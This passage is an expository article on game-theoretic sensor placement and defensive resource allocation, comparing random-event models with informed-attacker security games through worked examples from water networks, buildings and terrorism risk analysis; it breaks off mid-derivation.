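# Placing sensors against an informed attacker: security games compared with random-attack models

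## The sensor placement problem and the game theory it needs

Sensor placement is the problem of deciding where to put a limited number of detectors, such as cameras in a building or leak detectors on gas and water pipes, when there are too few to cover every place worth watching. Some of the events that the sensors should catch are accidents, such as a corroded pipe bursting, which happen regardless of where the detectors are. Others are deliberate, and an attacker can look for a stretch of pipe that no detector covers. Planners can use averages to prepare for accidents, but to prepare for an attacker they need game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. The two methods can lead to different placements of the same sensors.

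### Targets, sensors and misses

The defender has a set of targets. Target $i$ has a value $v_i$, the loss she suffers if an event there goes undetected. A sensor that watches target $i$ catches an event there with detection probability $d_i$. A placement assigns each of her sensors to a location.

In *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2024) distinguish the locations where a detector can be placed from the components that someone might attack. A detector may watch several components from one location, and they call these components the location's monitoring set. Monitoring sets may overlap, so two detectors can watch the same pipe. Detection probabilities also vary by location. For example, an infrared camera that finds gas leaks by their temperature may work much worse over buried pipe or through concrete.

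Some sensors stay where the installer put them. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) deals instead with detectors that inspectors can shift around a pipe network. A defender with movable sensors need not settle on one placement for good. She can draw a new one at random every night, and what then matters for target $i$ is its coverage probability $c_i$, the chance that a sensor is watching it on a given draw. If at most one sensor watches a target at a time, the expected loss from an event at target $i$ is

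$$L_i = v_i\,(1 - d_i c_i).$$

If a room is worth 1 and a camera with a detection probability of 0.8 is there half the time, the loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), a paper on nested optimisation problems, uses the same linear form for the attacker's payoff, which is a reward minus a constant times the probability that the defender protects the target.

Ten sensors and a hundred locations allow about 17 trillion placements, but the defender can work with just a hundred coverage probabilities instead, one for each location. *Game Theory for Security* (Tambe, Jain and colleagues) explains that this simplification is valid in its model because the payoff depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender was covering it. The simplification can fail when one sensor covers several locations at once. For example, a sensor that watches either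 rooms 1 and 2 or rooms 3 and 4 can never cover room 1 more often than room 2, so some coverage probabilities that respect the limit on total coverage still can't be produced by any mix of placements. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) calls such restrictions scheduling constraints.

### What the attacker knows

A random attacker is a source of events whose probabilities $q_i$ do not depend on where the sensors are. The term covers rust and frost as well as a vandal who tries doors at random. The defender's expected loss is $\sum_i q_i v_i (1 - d_i c_i)$. If each sensor watches one target, she minimises that loss by putting her sensors where $q_i v_i d_i$ is largest and leaving them there.

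Suppose a building has two rooms, an archive and a workshop, each worth 1, and one camera that detects every incident in the room it watches. If 70% of incidents happen in the archive, a camera fixed there leaves an expected loss of 0.3. Tossing a coin each night to choose the camera's room raises the expected loss to 0.5. Randomising never helps against a random attacker, because the expected loss from a mix of placements is an average of their separate expected losses and cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

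An informed attacker chooses his target using what he knows about the targets' values and the defender's placement. He may know the values, the odds with which the defender draws each placement, or the placement in force tonight, and the difference matters a good deal. Suppose the archive is now worth 3 and the workshop 1, and the camera is in the archive nine nights in ten.

| What the attacker knows | Where he goes | Expected loss |
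|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random attacker) | Each room half the time | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 |
| Values only | Archive | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Values and placement odds | Workshop | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Values and tonight's placement | The room without the camera | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |

An attacker who knows only the rooms' values does worse than one who picks a room by coin toss, because the defender expected someone to want the archive. He does not count as an informed attacker here, since he knows nothing about the defence. Learning the odds of the camera being in each room triples his expected gain, and seeing where the camera is raises it by another third.

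If the attacker sees tonight's placement, randomising does not help the defender. Her best option is to keep the camera in the archive permanently and accept a loss of 1 in the workshop. Randomising helps when the attacker may know the probability of each placement but cannot see which one was chosen.

### One camera and two equal rooms

Let both rooms be worth 1 again. A payoff is the number a player attaches to an outcome. The attacker's payoff is 1 if the camera misses him and 0 if it catches him, and the defender's is −1 or 0, respectively. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. The table lists the defender's loss.

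| | Attack on archive | Attack on workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera in archive** | 0 | 1 |
| **Camera in workshop** | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. If the camera is in the archive, the attacker's best response is to attack the workshop, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The defender's best response is then to move the camera to the workshop. That makes the archive the attacker's best response, so the defender moves the camera back and the cycle repeats. In every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching, so no fixed pair of choices is stable.

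The solution is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over a player's options from which the player draws one each time. Suppose the defender puts the camera in the archive with probability $c$ and in the workshop otherwise. An attack on the archive then succeeds with probability $1-c$, and an attack on the workshop with probability $c$. An attacker who knows these odds picks the target with the higher chance of success, so the defender minimizes that chance by setting $c = 1/2$. At $c = 0.6$, he would always attack the workshop and succeed with probability 0.6. The same reasoning applies to the attacker. If he attacked the archive with probability 0.6, the defender could put the camera there and limit his chance of success to 0.4, whereas choosing each target with probability 1/2 guarantees him a chance of 1/2.

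So the defender can hold her loss to 1/2, and the attacker can make sure it is no less. That number is the game value, the expected payoff that each side can guarantee whatever the other does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has one. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, restate his minimax theorem. With $p$ for the defender's odds, $q$ for the attacker's and $M$ for the table of losses, it reads

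$$\min_p \max_q \; p^{\top} M q \;=\; \max_q \min_p \; p^{\top} M q.$$

A linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, finds the value and the odds. For the two rooms, this means finding the smallest $v$ for which some $c$ satisfies both $1-c \le v$ and $c \le v$.

Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive* that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy. "Strategy" here means the probabilities with which a player chooses each option. The defender could publish her probabilities without weakening the guarantee, but an attacker who learned the outcome of tonight's coin toss would succeed every time.

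The pair of coin tosses is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the idea for any number of players and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. In the two-room game, an attacker who always chooses the archive still gets 1/2 if the defender keeps tossing her coin. A defender who always leaves her camera in one room also does no worse if the attacker keeps tossing his. She keeps to even odds because, if she favored one room, he could attack the other.

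### Committing first

Nash's definition fits players who choose without seeing each other's choices. But a building's security routine runs for months, so an attacker can study it before he acts. A Stackelberg game models this by having the defender commit first and the attacker respond after observing the commitment. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which a leading firm sets its output and the others follow.

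A player can gain by committing first, even when the opponent sees the commitment. *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, by An and Tambe, gives a small game in which the leader gets 3 if both players choose at once, 4 if she openly commits to the action she would not otherwise play, and 4.5 if she commits to a coin toss between the two. She gains because her commitment changes the follower's best reply. Zero-sum games offer no such gain, so the two-room game is worth 1/2 whether or not the leader commits first.

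Tambe and colleagues supply a two-target case that is not zero-sum.

| | Defender, if covering | Defender, if not | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Target 2** | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender can cover only one target at a time, and covers target 1 with probability $c$ and target 2 otherwise. The attacker cares only about getting through, so he attacks the target less likely to be covered. If $c$ is below 1/2, he attacks target 1 and the defender's expected payoff is $10c$; if $c$ is above 1/2, he attacks target 2 and her expected payoff is $-10c$. At exactly 1/2 he is indifferent, and she gets 5 if he attacks target 1 or −5 if he attacks target 2.

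A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment, assuming that an indifferent attacker picks the option she prefers. Here it gives $c = 1/2$ and a payoff of 5. She can get as close to 5 as she likes without relying on this tie-breaking rule. At $c = 0.49$, for example, the attacker expects 0.02 from target 1 and −0.02 from target 2, so he strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets 4.9. But without the rule she would have no best commitment, because she could always do better by moving $c$ closer to 1/2. This is one reason Sinha and colleagues find the strong version attractive.

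At $c = 0.49$ the attacker loses only 0.04 by switching to target 2, but the switch cuts the defender's payoff from 4.9 to −4.9. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that this kind of weakness is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single best commitment, and it either involves no randomising or is unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. Security games have more structure than freely drawn payoffs, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them, but the two-target case above has this weakness. Zero-sum games do not have it, because two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

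### Diminishing returns

With several sensors to place, the defender also needs to know what each extra one is worth. Put a camera with detection probability 0.8 in the archive, and the chance of catching an event there rises from 0 to 0.8. A second camera in the same room, failing independently of the first, raises it to 0.96, a gain of only 0.16. An objective is submodular if it has such diminishing returns throughout. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, write the condition as

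$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T)$$

for every set of sensors $S$ contained in a larger set $T$, and every sensor $x$ outside $T$. They picture sensors as overlapping discs on a map: a new disc adds less fresh ground when more discs are already down.

Krause and Guestrin (2007), in *Near-Optimal Observation Selection Using Submodular Functions*, found submodularity in many monitoring problems, including water networks. Finding the best set of locations is usually intractable for large problems, but a greedy planner can add one sensor at a time wherever it helps most. When the only limit is the number of sensors and an extra one never hurts, submodularity guarantees that this method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum.

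Expected detection of random events is submodular, but worst-case detection need not be. If an attacker sees the placement before choosing between two equal rooms, a perfect camera in one room catches him with probability 0, because he attacks the other. A camera in the second room raises that probability to 1. The second camera adds more than the first, which submodularity rules out. Because the first adds nothing by itself, a planner who buys cameras one by one sees no reason to buy any.

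### Where the models came from

The earliest forerunner of the sensor games is the hide-and-seek game that von Neumann published in 1953. *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) sets out its rules. One player hides in a cell of a square table of positive numbers while the other picks a row or column. If the seeker's choice contains the hider's cell, the hider pays the seeker the number in that cell. Otherwise the hider pays nothing. Each row or column is in effect a sensor location, and its cells are the monitoring set.

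Flood solves a table with 2 and 10 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The hider should use the cell worth 1 with probability 10/11 and the cell worth 10 with probability 1/11. Every row and column contains exactly one of those two cells, so the hider loses 10/11 on average whichever row or column the seeker picks. The seeker covers the cell worth 1 ten times as often as the cell worth 10, where the large penalty is the main deterrent. A sensor planner should be careful in applying this result, because the values in von Neumann's game are what the hider loses when found, whereas a target's value is what the defender loses when an attack goes undetected. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) later extended the game to several hidden items and to searches that can fail, and showed that it covers sensor placement problems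 whose monitoring sets do not overlap.

In network interdiction games, the evader chooses a route instead of a hiding place. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) models an evader who chooses a path between two points of a network and an interdictor who sets up an inspection point on one link. Each link has a known chance of detection. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but network flow methods efficiently find the best probabilities for each player to use when choosing a path or link.

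Security games followed in the later 2000s, combining Stackelberg's order of moves with a list of targets and payoffs. *Playing games for security*, by Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, presented an early algorithm for a defender unsure which type of attacker she faces. Sinha and colleagues date the first applications to 2006. Early users included airport police and the US Coast Guard.

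## Random events and deliberate attacks as different kinds of risk

Water engineers met in Cincinnati in 2006 to compare ways of placing sensors in drinking-water networks. Sinha and colleagues date the first applications of security games to the same year. Fear of deliberate contamination had prompted much of the engineers' work, but their models did not include an attacker who chose where to strike. They gave each possible event a fixed probability and looked for the placement with the best average result. This is the right way to plan for accidents. Risk analysts have disagreed about whether it also works for attacks, and the answer depends largely on whether the probabilities stay the same once the sensors are in place.

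### The best placement on average

In *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008) write the planner's problem in a general form. She lists the possible events $i$, such as contamination entering at one junction at one time of day, and gives each a probability $P(i)$. Each event carries a penalty $\pi_i(t)$, for example the number of people affected, which grows with the time $t$ until a sensor detects it. If no sensor ever does, the penalty reaches its maximum, $\pi_i(\infty)$. Let $T(A,i)$ be the time at which the first sensor in placement $A$ notices event $i$. The planner maximises the expected penalty reduction

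$$R(A)=\sum_i P(i)\,\bigl[\pi_i(\infty)-\pi_i(T(A,i))\bigr],$$

the probability of each event times the benefit of detecting it, added up over all events. For events that cost $v_i$ if missed and nothing if caught, this is the same as minimising the expected loss from a random attacker.

Adding a sensor never lowers $R$, but the gain shrinks as more sensors are added. The benefit from an event depends only on the first sensor to detect it, so a new sensor helps only with events it detects before every existing sensor does. This makes $R$ submodular, so the greedy method's guarantee of $1-1/e$ applies.

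The proof, which Krause and colleagues credit to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978), is short. Suppose the planner has $k$ sensors and the best placement of $k$ sensors would achieve $R^*$. At any stage there is a gap between $R^*$ and what she has so far. If she added all $k$ sensors of the best placement to her own, she would close the whole gap. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from those $k$ sensors add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction $1-1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ rounds

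$$R(A_{\text{greedy}})\;\ge\;\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-\tfrac1k\bigr)^k\Bigr]R^*\;\ge\;\bigl(1-\tfrac1e\bigr)R^*.$$

The guarantee is 75% for two sensors, about 64% for twenty, and never less than 63%.

A greedy planner, which chooses sensors one at a time, can miss the best placement. For example, six events are equally likely. A sensor at X detects events 1, 2 and 3, one at Y detects 4, 5 and 6, and one at Z detects 2, 3, 4 and 5. With two sensors to place, the greedy planner starts with Z, because it detects the most events, and then adds X or Y, for a total of five. Sensors at X and Y would have detected all six.

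Once the sensors are placed, the planner can calculate how far her placement might fall short of the best one. Krause and colleagues work out how much each unused location would add to the finished placement, then sum the $k$ largest gains. The best placement cannot beat the current one by more than that sum. Here the only unused location would add one event, so the best possible total is at most six, and her placement achieves at least five-sixths of it.

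The guarantee covers the sensors' benefit, not the harm that remains. In the six-event case, the best placement misses nothing, so its remaining harm is zero, and no multiple of zero covers the event that the greedy placement misses. Krause and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee remaining harm within any fixed multiple of the minimum unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

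### A contest built on random events

In *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)*, Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues (2008) describe a contest held at the Cincinnati meeting. They consider deliberate contamination the hardest threat to a water system to address, partly because nobody knows where or when it will happen. The contest rules represented this uncertainty by making contamination equally likely to begin at any junction and at any time. Fifteen teams submitted designs with five and with twenty sensors for two networks, one with 126 junctions and the other with 12,523. Both were real networks that the organisers had altered to hide their identity. Variants of the task made the contamination last longer, delayed the emergency response by three hours, or started two contaminations at once.

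The organisers scored each design on the average time to detection, number of people affected and volume of contaminated water consumed, and on the share of events detected. Designs that did well on the three averages tended to do badly on the share detected, so there was no overall winner. The organisers instead counted each team's nondominated designs, those that no rival could match on every score and beat on at least one. Krause's team, which used the greedy method, had the most, with 26.

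The conflict between the scores is clearest for five sensors in the small network. One design detected 80% of events, after an average of 1,068 minutes and with an average of 258 people affected. Another detected only 24%, with averages of 391 minutes and 142 people. The second design looks faster and safer partly because the organisers left undetected events out of those averages. They did so because a small undetected spill at the edge of the network would otherwise count as an enormous delay, and a planner trying to cut the average delay would then move sensors out to the edges. Krause's team pointed out that the missed events might be critical, and they would matter most if an informed attacker were choosing the event.

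Even with twenty sensors, no design for the large network detected more than 42% of events. Many of the missed events were probably minor, since the average spill reached about 2% of the network and many reached closer to 0.2%. But when Krause and colleagues simulated all 3.6 million events that the rules allowed for this network, they found a few that spread through a large part of it. These events are so rare that a planner who samples a small random subset will probably miss them. Their rarity among all possible events is not evidence of how often a deliberate attacker would choose one.

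By the contest's own criteria, the greedy method did far better than its guarantee. In the small network, it found the best possible placement of up to six sensors to minimise detection time. Ten greedily placed sensors cut the expected number of people affected there from about 900 to 91, and no placement of ten could have brought it below 74. Intuitive rules did poorly. In the large network, for example, putting sensors at the junctions with the most people was no better than placing them at random.

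Ostfeld and colleagues list the assumption of equal threat as one of the contest's limits, and want planners to give more weight to areas where the threat is greater. Better weights would help against accidents, but they would still describe a random attacker, because the planner would fix them before placing her sensors, as if the threat would not shift in response. Krause and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the smallest penalty reduction over all events. This score is not submodular, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee does not apply, and they later developed a separate algorithm, SATURATE, for it.

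### When the odds depend on the defence

The US Department of Homeland Security has used a similar calculation for terrorism:

$$\text{risk}=\text{threat}\times\text{vulnerability}\times\text{consequence}.$$

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. For a target with a sensor, these are $q_i$, $1-d_ic_i$ and $v_i$, and their product is that target's term in the random-attacker sum. Multiplying the three is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors.

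Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended using probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorists are no different from natural hazards or machines in this respect. On this view, a probability measures the analyst's uncertainty, and she can be as uncertain about what a person will do as about the weather. Experts might, for instance, judge how likely various attacks are by how hard each would be to carry out.

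Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike storms, may respond to the analysis itself. Suppose the defender's experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and chooses the one in the middle. The ranking is now wrong because he learned it, since the attacks at the top have probability zero. An attacker unsure of his own chances might instead choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then be correct only because he followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

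The same thing can happen without a published ranking if the attacker can see the sensors. In the earlier two-room building, 70% of incidents happen in the archive, so a camera fixed there leaves an expected loss of 0.3, but only while that percentage holds. If an informed attacker sees the camera and goes to the workshop, the loss is 1.

Vulnerability can also depend on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who checks his chances every day and attacks only when the probability of success is at least $p$. If that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on a given day, an attacker with $p=0.5$ waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time, while one with $p=0.9$ waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The target and its defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst must know how patient the attacker is before estimating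 "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs".

Past data do not settle the matter. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, so the defender seems to need more protection against type A. But some of the attackers were elite and some ordinary:

| Success rate | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Elite attackers** | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
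| **Ordinary attackers** | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **All attackers** | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the combined totals only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens her defences against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

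The probability of a deliberate attack is also harder to define than that of a random event. An analyst can measure someone's belief about rain by offering a ticket that pays out if it rains, because the ticket has no effect on the weather. *Assessing Strategic Risk* explains that this method fails against an opponent because offering the bet changes the game and the players' incentives. A defender who holds a ticket that pays if the archive is the target has a reason to leave the archive open, and an attacker who knows about the ticket will take that into account. The paper instead defines probability using only the strategies the players actually have. The resulting probabilities need not be unique, although the expected payoffs are.

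### The two-plan example

Keeping the analysis secret does not remove every problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker knows nothing about the defender's calculations and cares only about whether his attack succeeds. He can choose plan A, which both sides think has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which they think has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or split her budget, which cuts the toll of each plan to 200,000.

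A conventional analyst reasons that the attacker will choose B, since 60% is more than 30%. Defending against B then leaves an expected loss of 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 lives, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits her budget, so she should spend all of it on defending against B.

Now suppose that the attacker can investigate B before he acts and find out for certain whether it would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would fail, and tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The chance of a successful attack by plan A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Defending only against B saves

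$$0.6\times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

lives on average, while splitting the budget saves

$$0.6\times 800{,}000+0.12\times 800{,}000=576{,}000.$$

The split is better by 36,000 lives, although B is still the more likely attack. But if A's chance of success were below 18.75% instead of 30%, defending only against B would again be best.

The conventional answer is also right if the attacker learns too little from his research to change his mind. Brown and Cox suppose that the research can change his estimate of B's chance of success only to 40% or 80%, and of A's only to 25% or 35%. Even with the worst news about B and the best about A, he prefers B, 40% to 35%. The defender can therefore predict his choice without knowing what he found, and should defend against B.

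Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation when the defender does not know what the attacker can find out. The defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what she knows, then picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that list. Brown and Cox's assumptions give the following expected numbers of lives lost.

| What the attacker can learn | Defend against A | Defend against B | Split |
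|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing decisive** | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| **Whether B would work** | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| **Whether each would work, choosing A if both would** | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The split loses at most 144,000 lives, whereas defending against B alone can lose 342,000. In the first row, however, the split loses 60,000 more lives than defending against B alone.

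In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans attacks less often but causes no fewer deaths. He gives up 28% of the time, but only when the attack would have failed. Without any defence, the chance of a successful attack is 72% whether he can research B alone or both plans, and only 60% if he can research neither. Brown and Cox are therefore wrong to conclude, from how often he gives up, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans.

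The example is also weaker evidence against the risk formula than it may seem. An analyst who enters a threat of 0.6 and a vulnerability of 1 for plan B, and 0.4 and 0.3 for plan A, gets the correct loss for every defence. The same numbers work each time because the defences reduce only the death toll, which this attacker ignores when he chooses a plan. Ezell and colleagues could say that the analyst should have used those numbers from the start, since she knew that the attacker would do research. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what the attacker may learn, but complain that analysts leave it out. The self-defeating ranking is harder for Ezell and colleagues to accommodate, because any number the analyst writes down may change the value she was trying to estimate.

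### Concentrating or spreading the defence

*Nature Plays with Dice*, by Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), compares the best defences against random events and deliberate attacks. In its linear model, which Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012) restate in *Allocating Multiple Defensive Resources in a Zero-Sum Game Setting*, site $i$ suffers damage $b_i$ if undefended, and each unit of resource spent there reduces the damage by $a_i$. With $x_i$ units, the remaining damage is $b_i-a_ix_i$, or zero if that is negative. The defender has $C$ units in all.

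Against a random threat that hits site $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, she minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(b_i-a_ix_i)^+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A unit at site $i$ buys an expected reduction of $\pi_ia_i$ until the site is fully protected. So she ranks the sites by $\pi_ia_i$, protects the first completely, moves to the second, and continues until the money runs out. At most one site ends up partly protected.

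Against an attacker who picks the site where he can do the most damage, she minimises the largest remaining damage instead. The solution is

$$x_i=\frac{(b_i-\theta)^+}{a_i},\qquad \text{with }\theta\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i x_i=C.$$

She lowers every site that starts above the level $\theta$ to that level and allocates nothing to the rest. She allocates units first to the most damaging site until it is level with the second, then to both until they are level with the third, and so on.

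Suppose four sites would suffer damage of 12, 9, 6 and 3, and random events hit them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The defender has 12 units of resource, each of which removes one unit of damage.

| Plan | Units spent at each site | Damage remaining | Expected damage from a random event | Damage from an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12, 9, 6, 3 | 9.0 | 12 |
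| **Best against random events** | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 6, 3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| **Best against an informed attacker** | 7, 4, 1, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| **In proportion to damage** | 4.8, 3.6, 2.4, 1.2 | 7.2, 5.4, 3.6, 1.8 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The plan for random events puts all twelve units at the first site and leaves the second unprotected. The plan for an informed attacker leaves him three equally good targets, none of them very good, and doesn't require an estimate of where he will strike. By contrast, if the first two sites swapped probabilities, the best plan against random events would move nine of its twelve units from the first site to the second.

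Dividing the budget in proportion to damage does worse in this case than the informed-attacker plan on both measures. Golany and colleagues (2009) describe proportional allocation as common practice and find that it is optimal for neither kind of risk. Actual spending can be spread even more evenly. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of Partially Strategic Attackers*, list federal security grants to 47 US urban areas for the 2004 fiscal year next to estimates of expected property losses from terrorism. New York City had about 52% of the expected losses and received 7% of the money. Fresno received $7.1 million against expected losses of $0.2 million.

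The linear model also applies to movable sensors. If $x_i$ is the coverage probability $c_i$, the damage with no sensor is $b_i=v_i$, and the reduction per unit of coverage is $a_i=v_id_i$, then the remaining damage is $v_i(1-d_ic_i)$. The one extra restriction is that $c_i$ cannot exceed 1. A fixed camera is harder to fit into the model because a planner cannot split it among several locations.

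Golany and colleagues (2012) prove that in the game with one divisible resource, the defender never has to take any of it away from a site when her budget grows. With two kinds of resource, she sometimes does. In their example, undefended damage is 2 at the first site and 1 at the second. Each unit of the first resource reduces damage by 1 at the first site or 0.6 at the second, and each unit of the second resource reduces it by 0.8 or 0.2. If the defender has only one unit of the first resource, she puts it at the first site, and the worst remaining damage is 1. Suppose she then acquires two units of the second resource. If she leaves the original unit where it is, she can reduce the worst damage to 0.68. If she moves it to the second site and puts both new units at the first, she can reduce it to 0.4. A planner who buys different kinds of detector over several years may therefore regret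 where she installed the early ones, even if each purchase was the best she could make at the time.

This assumes that the attacker values the sites as the defender does. Powell (2009) drops that assumption in *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"*, where the defender allocates her resources first and the attacker responds. In equilibrium she still minimises the attacker's best payoff. She therefore equalises the sites' worth to him, even where losing one would hurt her more than losing another. Among sites equally good for him, he then strikes the one whose loss harms her least, which is the tie-breaking rule of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

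### One budget for attacks and disasters

Most defenders face both attackers and accidents. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) considers threats that are partly strategic and partly nonstrategic, such as the danger to public health from bioterrorism and from natural outbreaks of new diseases. He also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence, and a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers.

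Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose how much effort to put in as well as where. In one of their examples with a single target, effort $a$ and defensive investment $d$ give a probability of damage

$$P(a,d)=\frac{a}{10\,(a+d+c)},$$

where $c$ is the security the target has to begin with. The attacker gains $u$ if he causes damage and pays for his effort, so he maximises $uP-a$. His best response is

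$$a=\sqrt{\tfrac{u}{10}(d+c)}-(d+c)$$

as long as this is positive, and no attack otherwise. With $u=160$ and $c=1$, it works out as follows. The last column shows a random hazard whose force stays at the attacker's initial level of 3.

| Defensive investment | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Same, with effort fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
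| 8 | 3 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 1.6% |

A little protection makes this attacker try harder, which cancels part of its effect, but a lot of protection makes him give up, so it achieves more than it would against a random hazard of the same initial force. A planner who treats attacks as random will therefore overrate small investments in protection and underrate large ones. If the target is worth less to the attacker, any investment reduces his effort.

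The attacker's effort can also change how much the defender spends on protection against disasters. If an extra dollar is equally easy to raise at any level of total spending, she buys the same disaster protection whatever the attacker does. If money gets harder to raise as total spending grows, spending more on one risk makes it harder to fund protection against the other. As the attacker's effort rises from a low level, she then shifts money from disasters to terrorism. Beyond some point, protection against the attacker is no longer worth its cost, and she shifts the money back to disasters.

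Zhuang and Bier also prove that the defender does at least as well by revealing her investments before the attacker chooses as by keeping them secret, provided that the attacker has only one best response to the investments she would make in secret. She could always announce those same investments, and she may find better ones. They offer the model for qualitative insight and do not expect it to guide specific decisions, because its parameters are hard to estimate.

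A leak detector responds to gas whether the cause is rust or sabotage, so it is hard to classify as protection against only random events or only deliberate attacks. *Defending against Terrorism, Natural Disaster, and All Hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds a third option, protection that works against both. A detector may serve both purposes, but the best location for detecting a leak caused by rust may not be the best for detecting one caused by sabotage.

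A planner who cannot tell which kind of event she will face can compare the losses from guessing wrong. In the four-site example, planning for an informed attacker adds 0.6 to the loss if events are random, while planning for random events adds 4 if they are deliberate. Of these two plans, the first is better when the chance of an informed attacker exceeds about 13%. Shan and Zhuang made the same kind of comparison with the data on 47 urban areas, for a defender who wrongly believes that the attacker always adapts to her defences and one who wrongly believes that he never does. The first mistake generally led to the smaller loss, even when the chance of an attacker who does not adapt was well above 50%.

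## An attacker who chooses a target

The security game is the usual model for deciding how often a movable sensor should watch each target when the attacker is informed. The defender chooses the probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not the sensor's current placement, and picks one target. The game ends after one attack. An and Tambe use this version for airports, ports and trains, where attacks are rare and carefully planned. For poaching, where offenders keep coming back, they use a repeated game.

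### Four payoffs for each target

In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe each target by four numbers, which are the defender's and attacker's payoffs from an attack when a sensor is watching the target and when none is. In their example, an attack on a watched target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, and an attack on an unwatched target gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30.

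Her strategy is then a coverage vector, a list of coverage probabilities $c=(c_1,\dots,c_n)$. If the attacker gets $A_i^c$ from target $i$ when it is covered and $A_i^u$ when it is not, he expects

$$A_i(c)=c_iA_i^c+(1-c_i)A_i^u .$$

With the numbers above this is $30-40c_i$, which reaches zero at 75% coverage. The defender's expected payoff $D_i(c)$ has the same form. With $m$ sensors that each watch one target, she solves

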